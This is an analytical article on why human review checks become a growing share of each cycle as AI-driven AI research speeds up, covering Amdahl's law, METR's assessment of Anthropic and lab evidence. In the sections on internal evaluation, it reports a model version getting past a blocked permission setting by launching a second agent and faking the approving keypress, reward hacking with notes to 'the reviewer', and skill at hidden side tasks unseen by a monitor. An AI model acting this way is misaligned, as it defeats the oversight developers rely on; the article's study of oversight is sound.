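# Human review as a bottleneck in AI research that speeds up with each generation

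## How AI research loops work and where people check them

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building AI: writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once people built a machine smarter than themselves. In a modest form, it is now ordinary practice. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) summarized a July 2025 Center for Security and Emerging Technology workshop with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They found that the leading AI companies use their own best models to help build better ones, and that each new generation of models takes on tasks that used to need a person. People still set the direction of the research and check the work.

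Recursive self-improvement is the further point at which AI systems build their own successors without human work. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, places that point in the future and treats it as possible rather than inevitable. Some people use the term more loosely. Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models. Under the stricter definition, this is automated AI research, because the scientists still do part of the work.

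### From an idea to the next model

A research loop is the repeated sequence of proposing, building, training, testing and approving that produces a new model, which then helps to run the next round. One pass through the loop is a generation. For a developer that has Model 1, the next generation runs from the first ideas for Model 2 to the day Model 2 takes over research work from Model 1. The developer's successive models form its lineage.

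The pass begins with ideas, such as a change to the training data or a guess about why Model 1 fails at some task. AI systems can propose ideas and, to some extent, rank them, though people still mostly choose which problems matter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases beating human experts. In a related test, Anthropic took 129 moments from its own research sessions at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of the model Mythos Preview to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked these moments because the human choice left room for improvement.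 On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The next step is to turn the idea into an experiment by writing code and collecting or generating data. AI does more at this step than at any other. Engineers at Anthropic give Claude a goal, often loosely specified, and review its work. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues summarized, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

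Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the code, or as hard as keeping a job running across thousands of machines. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days. Chan and colleagues point out that monitoring the largest training runs takes rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that there is little data on how well AI systems help with this.

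In the analysis after a run, AI systems draw the charts and look for patterns across runs, and people decide which results to believe. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents handled every step described so far except choosing the problem. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, with roughly $18,000 in computing costs. However, people had also written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

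The developer combines the changes that worked and trains Model 2 in full. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pretraining produces a raw model that is good at predicting text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant. AI systems already filter training data and grade answers at large scale and low cost, work that once required human judgment. People still decide whether to start the run.

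Finally, staff test Model 2, partly with automated tools, to learn what it can do and whether it misbehaves. If the people responsible are satisfied with the results, the developer's own researchers start using it. Toner and colleagues found that this often happens before the public has access. The loop therefore closes when the researchers start using the model, and a public launch may come weeks later or not at all.

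### Four checks that run at human speed

A human-paced check is a review, evaluation or sign-off whose duration depends on how fast people read, test, discuss and decide. Four kinds matter in the loop. Developers publish few figures on how long these checks take, so the times in the table are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Check | Purpose | What waits for it | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
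| Code review | Catch bugs and security flaws; keep the code understandable | One change to the codebase | Minutes to days |
| Approval of experiments and training runs | Spend computing power well; avoid training a model the developer cannot oversee | The start of a run | Minutes for a small experiment, days or more for a full training run |
| Evaluation of a new model | Find dangerous abilities and bad behavior | Internal use, public use or both | Days to months |
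| Release decision | Weigh the evaluation results, safeguards and remaining risks | Public launch | Days to weeks |

Code review is the most frequent of the four, and AI has changed it the most. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. People also review code, and the company already describes human review as a bottleneck.

Approval of a training run could take longer than a few days' discussion. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how strong their models can be, measured partly by pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw model predicts text. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but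 listed drawbacks of using loss. Under such a rule, developers would have to wait for safety research to reach the milestone, and nobody can know in advance how long that would take.

Evaluation time varies the most, because the questions vary. An automated test of coding skill can finish overnight, but an outside inquiry that relies on interviews and internal records takes longer. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team at the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied computing, staffing and survey data. It was assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether a particular model was safe to use, so the 11 weeks show how long a thorough outside review can take but don't indicate the usual wait before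 a launch.

The release decision comes last. It depends on the evaluation but is separate from it. If an evaluation shows that a model can help with cyberattacks, someone must still decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to limit access or hold the model back.

### Which checks set the pace

Cycle time is the calendar time one generation takes. Suppose Model 2 takes 120 days. Experiments take 46 days, training takes 50, and the other 24 are spent waiting for people: 4 for review of the training code, 5 for approval of the training run and 15 for evaluation before internal use.

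Those 24 days lie on the critical path, the sequence of steps that must each finish before the next can start, so a delay in any of them delays the whole cycle. Much of the other checking done during the same months doesn't lengthen the cycle. If an engineer spends three days reviewing a change to a charting tool while Model 2 is still in training, Model 2 arrives no later. Hours of human review are therefore a poor measure of how much review slows a developer down. The cycle may slip by a week just because one executive is away.

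The release decision may or may not lengthen the cycle. Suppose it takes another 10 days. If Model 2 is already helping to build Model 3 by then, only the public release is delayed. If the developer requires the full release review before its own researchers may use the model, the cycle grows to 130 days. The second policy is slower, but it better guards against the risk that a flawed model could shape its successor inside the company before anyone outside has seen it.

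A less careful lineage that did the same research at the same speed but skipped all 24 days of checking would finish in 96 days instead of 120. If later generations shorten the 96 days of research but still spend 24 days on checks, the checks will make up more of each cycle.

### How much of the work AI does

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure covers lines that reach production. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures who decided what the code should do or how much correction it needed.

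A broader figure followed in September, with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude, the company said, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, the number that Campbell (2026) put in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The word has a particular meaning, which comes from a scale that the research group Epoch AI proposed in June. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows its method from O*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. It divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5:

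- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally handy, for instance for looking things up, but the work goes on as before.
- **2, "assists":** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything.
- **3, "collaborates":** AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- **4, "leads":** AI carries out most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
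- **5, "autonomous":** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

When Claude "leads" a task at level 4, a person still approves the output, but supervising and approving are nearly all the person does. As tasks move from level 3 to level 4, people shift from doing research to checking it. Most of the checking disappears only at level 5.

The 26% figure deserves some caution because Epoch AI describes its own ratings as quite subjective, and Claude did much of the rating at Anthropic. If Claude misjudged how much help it needed, that would distort the figure. Anthropic also has an interest in how the result looks, though it is not obvious in which direction. The figure is more useful for tracking one developer over time with the same method than for comparing developers.

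Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention had become the limit on what the agents could produce. An agent's hour and a person's hour are not equal amounts of research, but the ratio gives a sense of how much output there is for each person to look at.

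The published share of AI-written code is lower at Google. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues put it at 50% of new code, citing Google's parent company, Alphabet. These shares don't measure how often a person had to step in, which affects delay more directly. Instant code saves a developer little calendar time if each change then waits in a queue for an engineer to review it.

### What handing over the checks would mean

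Automation could widen or narrow what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers widen the gap when they produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can review. They may narrow it by freeing researchers' time for oversight and by leaving detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Automation could also speed up the development of tools that do some of the oversight. None of this helps if a company uses the time it saves to make its models more capable.

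The main proposed remedy is delegated checking, which means giving AI systems all or part of a check that people used to do. An AI system becomes a trusted AI checker when the developer acts on its verdicts without a person repeating the check. Anthropic's automated code reviewer is not a trusted checker as long as people review the same changes. Residual human time is the human-paced time left in a cycle after delegation. If AI checkers took over all but 6 of the 24 days in the example, the residual human time would be 6 days. The hope is that checking will have a proportional cost, meaning that it stays a constant fraction of the research it checks from one generation to the next.

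Do human checks take a growing share of each cycle as the rest of the loop gets faster? Can handing those checks to AI systems prevent that?

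## Why a check of fixed length takes a growing share of each cycle

Whether human checks take a growing share of each cycle depends partly on arithmetic from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued against the enthusiasm for building computers from many parallel processors. About 40% of the instructions executed in production went to what he called data management housekeeping, and that fraction had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would do little to speed it up. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but would very probably not cut it to a third. The remaining housekeeping alone would limit total throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, however fast the rest of the machine ran.

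The paper contains no equations. The formula now known as Amdahl's law appears in a later critique, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988). If a fraction *f* of a job must run in sequence and the rest runs *N* times faster, the whole job runs 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*) times faster. As *N* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*f*, so a job that is one-tenth sequential can never run more than ten times faster.

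Anthropic also applies Amdahl's law to organizations, and treats its own queue for human code review as one sign of it. In a research loop, the human-paced checks correspond to the housekeeping in Amdahl's argument.

### A loop that doubles its speed

Let *A* be the machine-paced time in the first cycle, *H* the human-paced time on the critical path, and *s* the factor by which the machine-paced work speeds up each generation. If the checks always take the same time, then:

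- cycle *n* lasts *A*/*s*ⁿ + *H*
- the human share of cycle *n* is *H*/(*A*/*s*ⁿ + *H*)

Suppose, as an illustration, that the first cycle has 90 days of machine work and 10 days of checks, and that each new model doubles the speed of the machine work. Doubling every generation is a strong assumption.

| Generation | Machine work (days) | Checks (days) | Cycle time (days) | Human share | Total days elapsed | Total days without checks |
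|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 18% | 155 | 135 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 31% | 187.5 | 157.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 47% | 208.8 | 168.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 15.6 | 64% | 224.4 | 174.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 78% | 237.2 | 177.2 |

Reviewers do the same work in generation 5 as in generation 0, but their share of the cycle rises because the rest of the cycle gets shorter. The ratio of human time to machine time doubles each generation, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9, and passes 1:1 in generation 4. The review also keeps every cycle at least ten days long.

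The checks also change which part of the cycle is most worth speeding up. In generation 0, halving the length of the checks would save 5 days out of 100, which a manager might not think worth any loss of care. In generation 5, it would save 5 days out of 12.8, while making all the machine work instantaneous would save only 2.8 days.

### From acceleration to a steady pace

Without checks, the cycles last 90 days, then 45, then 22.5, and so on, so the running total in the last column of the table never reaches 180 days. The model therefore allows an unlimited number of generations within half a year. No real loop could do that, since training takes some time on any hardware, but Good had this kind of acceleration in mind when he wrote of an "intelligence explosion".

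With checks, the total time for *N* generations approaches 180 + 10*N* days. The loop accelerates at first and then settles at one generation every ten days, which is still very fast by today's standards. It completes 18 generations by the end of the first year.

Gustafson found a way around this limit in computing. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson explained that people with a faster machine usually run a larger problem in about the same time, for example with a finer grid, rather than the same problem in less time, and the serial part hardly grows. He measured the speed-up against the time one processor would have needed for the larger problem.

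An AI developer could do the same by keeping every cycle at 100 days and filling the 90 machine days with more research. The human share would then stay at 10%, and generation 5 would contain 32 times as much research as generation 0. Amdahl's law limits how many generations fit into a year but not how much research each one contains.

This has two drawbacks. First, machine work in the example speeds up only when a new model takes over, so five doublings take 500 days on the slower schedule and about 224 days on the faster one. The gap narrows if the extra research makes each new model a bigger advance. Second, after five doublings the reviewers would have ten days to check the results of 32 times as much research. If they need more time, the human share rises after all.

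### Four premises

The argument that human checks come to dominate the cycle needs all of the following to be true:

1. The machine-paced work gets shorter each generation.
2. The human-paced checks do not.
3. The checks lie on the critical path.
4. Each generation needs its own checks.

The argument weakens if any of its assumptions is only partly true. For example, if a full training run takes 40 days on the available chips, the machine work can't get any shorter than that, and ten days of checks never exceed 20% of the cycle.

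Human checks can take a growing share of each cycle even as they get shorter, as long as human time shrinks more slowly than machine time. Suppose human time shrinks by a factor *h* each generation and machine time by a factor *s*. The human share grows if *h* is smaller than *s*, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if *h* is larger.

The human share of each cycle can grow without the pace leveling off. If machine time halves each generation while human time shrinks by a factor of 1.5, the human share in the example still rises, to 32% in generation 5 and toward 100% after that. But the cycles keep getting shorter, and all of them together take no more than 210 days, so the checks slow the acceleration but don't end it. The pace levels off only if human time stops shrinking at some point above zero.

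A single large cut in checking time would delay the bottleneck by only a few generations. If the developer cut the checks from ten days to one and they then stayed at one day, the human share of each cycle would pass half in generation 7 instead of generation 4. The floor would also fall, from ten days per generation to one.

### Which checks have to come first

A developer can reduce *H* without making any reviewer faster, by letting the research continue while the check is under way.

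The release decision is the easiest check to move off the critical path. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model it calls "Model 2" (unrelated to the Model 2 in the earlier example). According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company has no plan to release it, but employees use it heavily for coding and other work.

Evaluation before internal use is harder to move. Until 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as it looked ready in tests during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour check before the model could work as an agent in internal tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic said this was to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, and research leaders reviewed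 the findings before allowing the model to be used this way. One assessment replayed a week of real coding requests. In another, security specialists tested whether the model would try to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The check found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model went into internal use. But the check missed the most concerning behavior, which Anthropic found only later by monitoring employees' use of the model. In one case, after an earlier version of the model was blocked from using a setting that skips permission prompts, it started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated the keypress approving that agent's command. Anthropic's monitoring found agents launched with looser permissions than the user probably intended in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 responses, a tester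 has to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Automated tests can produce that many responses, but Anthropic found that its automated auditor had trouble faking the very long working sessions that worried the company most.

Part of the evaluation can't happen before the model is in use, because it consists of watching the model do real work. Blocking use for longer would probably have caught more problems, but Anthropic notes that restricting access to a few people makes it harder to test the model in settings as varied as those it will meet later. Some of the evaluation can be done before training ends. Anthropic tests models throughout the later stages of training, and after the Mythos Preview check it planned trial runs of the tests on earlier versions. Fixing problems during training leaves fewer to deal with while everyone waits, though the final version may still behave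 differently from the one tested.

The same distinction applies to code review and the approval of experiments. A reviewer can read a change to a charting tool after it goes into use, since a mistake there is easy to undo. A change to the code that decides what a model gets rewarded for needs review before use, because the model may spend weeks learning from a mistake. Small experiments can begin without approval if they risk only some computing time. A full training run has to wait for approval if the approval is meant to stop the developer from creating a model it can't oversee.

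### What is lost by not waiting

When work continues during a review, some of it may have to be discarded if the review finds a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking (earning rewards in training without doing the task as intended). The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a version from before the habit began, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

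In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, because faults had built up faster than it could fix them. The freeze lasted about a month while the company rebuilt the system, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Every repaired environment had to pass review again before it could enter another training run. The freeze shows how a check that normally runs alongside the research can end up holding it back, though it didn't necessarily delay the next model by a month, since other work could continue.

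Starting the next cycle before the check ends is often still faster than waiting. Suppose each check takes ten days, and one in five finds a problem that sets the work back ten days. Waiting adds ten days to every cycle, while starting early adds two on average. A developer that cared only about speed would wait only if such problems were common or caused very long setbacks.

The stronger case for waiting is that a developer can't undo some kinds of harm. Three days of training are easy to discard, but going back to an earlier version doesn't repair the damage if a model has leaked confidential data or broken into another company's computers. A flawed model might also have altered the code or data for its successor in ways that nobody notices. Checks that guard against such harm should come before the model gets the access it would need to cause it.

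Running checks alongside the research also works less well as the loop speeds up. Suppose the developer in the example puts each new model to work at once while its ten-day check runs in the background. The check of the generation 2 model finishes just before generation 3 is ready, since the next cycle takes 11.3 days. The check of the generation 3 model finishes after three more generations are complete, because those take only 5.6, 2.8 and 1.4 days. If the generation 3 model fails its check, the developer also has reason to distrust the three models that followed it.

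The developer could limit how many models may await a verdict at once. With a limit of one, the loop can't run faster than one generation every ten days, the same as if each check blocked the next generation. With a limit of three, it can reach three generations every ten days, provided there are enough reviewers to run three checks at once. Moving a check off the critical path therefore speeds up the loop by letting more unchecked models do research.

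### Does every generation need its own check?

Some checks are scheduled by date rather than once per generation. Anthropic publishes its risk reports, long assessments of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A ten-day check held once every 100 days takes at most a tenth of the time, however many generations fit in between. The share of time spent on human review stops growing, but as generations get shorter, more models take over research between one check and the next.

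A developer could also tie its checks to how much a model has changed. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* quotes an Anthropic policy that does this. If the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Such a rule saves time on minor updates but little in the example, where each model doubles the speed of research and would presumably count as significantly more capable. The policy also applies to released models, whereas a model can speed up the loop without being released. According to the post, Anthropic gave outside partners access to Mythos Preview before publishing the required discussion. If that is right, a developer can put a model into use before completing a check that its own rules require.

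Checking every generation matters most when each model differs from its predecessor in ways that affect safety. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, so a clean result for the older model would have been weak evidence that the newer one was safe in this respect.

### The debate over AI 2027

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the software engineer Steve Newman (2025) used Amdahl's law to challenge *AI 2027*, a prominent forecast of very fast AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. The forecast estimated how long people would need to reach a series of milestones without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. Its median estimates for unaided people included 19 years to go from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 to reach an AI much better than the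 best humans at every cognitive task. It compressed this work into a few years by assuming that AI would multiply the pace of progress by 25 at the superhuman researcher stage, by 250 at the next and eventually by 2,000.

Newman objected that such speeds are possible only if almost every part of the work accelerates. Building a model also involves cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. In the comments he gave an example with 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them but little help with the other ten, those ten still make up at least 1% of the original work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

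The forecasters had anticipated a version of this objection. They pointed out that an AI with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress even if the experiments took as long as before. Newman agreed that better choices can make up for some slow steps, but doubted that they could make up for all of them. Applied to human checks, the forecasters' point means that a loop stuck at ten days per generation could still make faster progress if each generation brought a larger improvement.

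Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. By the forecast's definition, a superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best people at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, so the weak steps are automated too. Such systems could also work 30 times faster than people, which would raise Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000 even if they were no better than people at the ten difficult activities. Greenblatt thought that a shortage of computing power was a more serious constraint, and that the forecast's multipliers were probably too high. One of the forecasters agreed with him about Amdahl's law but stressed that they were very uncertain.

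Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone, but added that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. He still doubted the largest speed-ups, partly because the supply of computing power, real-world data and human experts would stay fairly fixed.

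Other commenters questioned whether any slow step is indispensable. One noted that evolution needs millions of years to produce a flying animal, but people built aircraft using only methods that work within a human lifetime. AI researchers, the commenter suggested, might likewise avoid any method that needs months of experiments. Another suggested that Amdahl's law could even favor AI, if human research is slow mainly because of one task that people do badly. Newman answered that AI research doesn't depend so heavily on any single serial task. If he is right, fixing one bottleneck is less likely to bring a sudden gain, but it is more plausible that researchers could work around a slow step.

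These replies are more convincing for research tasks than for human checks. If an experiment takes too long, a researcher can look for a faster one that answers the same question. A check that requires a person's judgment has no such substitute unless the developer changes the rule. One commenter divided AI development into six kinds of work and thought it reasonable to leave out one of them, safety research and evaluation, when estimating how fast a company could improve its models internally. That is fair for a company that doesn't wait for its safety evaluations. If a company does wait, Greenblatt's reply applies only after it has handed the checks to AI. An AI reviewer that works 30 times faster than a person saves no time if a person still has to repeat the review.

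## Whether the rest of the loop is speeding up

The argument about human checks assumes that machine-paced work takes less time with each generation. Developers rarely publish how long a generation takes, so most of the evidence is instead about how much a developer's models improve per year. A developer could double that rate by completing twice as many generations per year or by making each new model twice as large an advance, but a ten-day check would become a larger share of the cycle only in the first case.

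### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which drew on staff interviews and internal data. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and took no payment (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

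Most of the team judged that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

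The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons. The Anthropic-only analysis may underrate the company's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff saw early signs of this ability.

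Lorica reported that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Bottlenecks could still slow Anthropic down. For example, code review could add days to every cycle even if progress is faster next year than this year.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. If METR saw a figure for the time Anthropic loses to human review, that figure was probably redacted too.

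Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

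### Did AI cause the jump?

Several writers have offered other explanations for the steeper trend. One appears in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress did not double in speed until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from the same kind of training about a year later. Nobody credited the 2024 jump to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much with research. If this explanation is right, there is no particular reason to expect another doubling.

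The timing also matches the arrival of Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so the pace could slow again once the gain from size is used up. Anthropic may also optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. The article also reports that the technology writer Ramez Naam said he used Claude Opus to adjust Mythos Preview's score for comparison with public scores.

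METR's data on newer, unreleased models make a single jump less likely, because those models kept improving at the faster rate. A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and finds that the data fit well if progress afterward was 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a large acceleration, but it would leave less for AI assistance to explain.

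### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

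A steady pace is compatible with Kavukcuoglu's later remark that AI helping to build AI was a major factor in the lab's gains. Improvements get harder to find as a field advances, so a lab may need more help from AI each year just to maintain the same pace. AI would then be responsible for much of the progress even though the pace stayed the same.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss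 fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The forum user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that ordinary human research could explain the break. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years and may then have fixed the problem, applied a backlog of improvements and used compute it had been unable to exploit. gw didn't claim to have proved this but thought any other explanation should have to beat it.

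OpenAI's loss data break from their earlier trend, while two broader capability indexes do not. On December 5, METR researchers suggested this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) from the Swedish news site Techkoll. A model that predicts text better would not necessarily gain as much from working at length on a problem.

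Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The evidence for faster progress is good at Anthropic, mixed at OpenAI and weak at Google DeepMind. There is even less evidence for shorter cycles. One of the few public clues is gw's estimate that five to six months passed between Spud and a later OpenAI model, Astra 6.2, but a single gap isn't enough to tell whether the gaps are shrinking.

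### Slow steps that don't involve people

Faster coding shortens a cycle only if writing code was the bottleneck. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. The extra experiments may lead to a better model, but they don't make it arrive sooner.

They also need compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers to double the company's overall progress. She treated a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency with which algorithms use it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, for overall progress to double. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty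 about how much AI contributed.

Finding more efficient algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter about equally, so with fixed compute the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Doubling the rate then takes 4 times as much effective labor, and tripling it takes 9 times. She raised her estimate to about 10 because improvements become harder to find. Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

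On these assumptions, most of a tenfold gain in labor is lost because compute doesn't grow with it. The loss gets worse as AI improves. To double the rate of discovery again without more compute, Anthropic would need another fourfold gain in labor.

Training time is a separate limit. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that extra chips don't solve this because some training calculations must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips.

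Data can also take time to produce. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers. Some of its environments train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and building those requires experts in attacking AI systems, who are in limited supply. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the broader objection that much of what a developer needs to know is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he argued, collecting the first useful data would take months, and the first attempt to train on it would fail.

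Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects AI to need much less new data than this. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible. Code and mathematics are also easy to check, so AI can generate its own practice problems and keep the ones with correct answers. His argument is strongest for coding and small experiments. It is weaker for research judgment, where a developer may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

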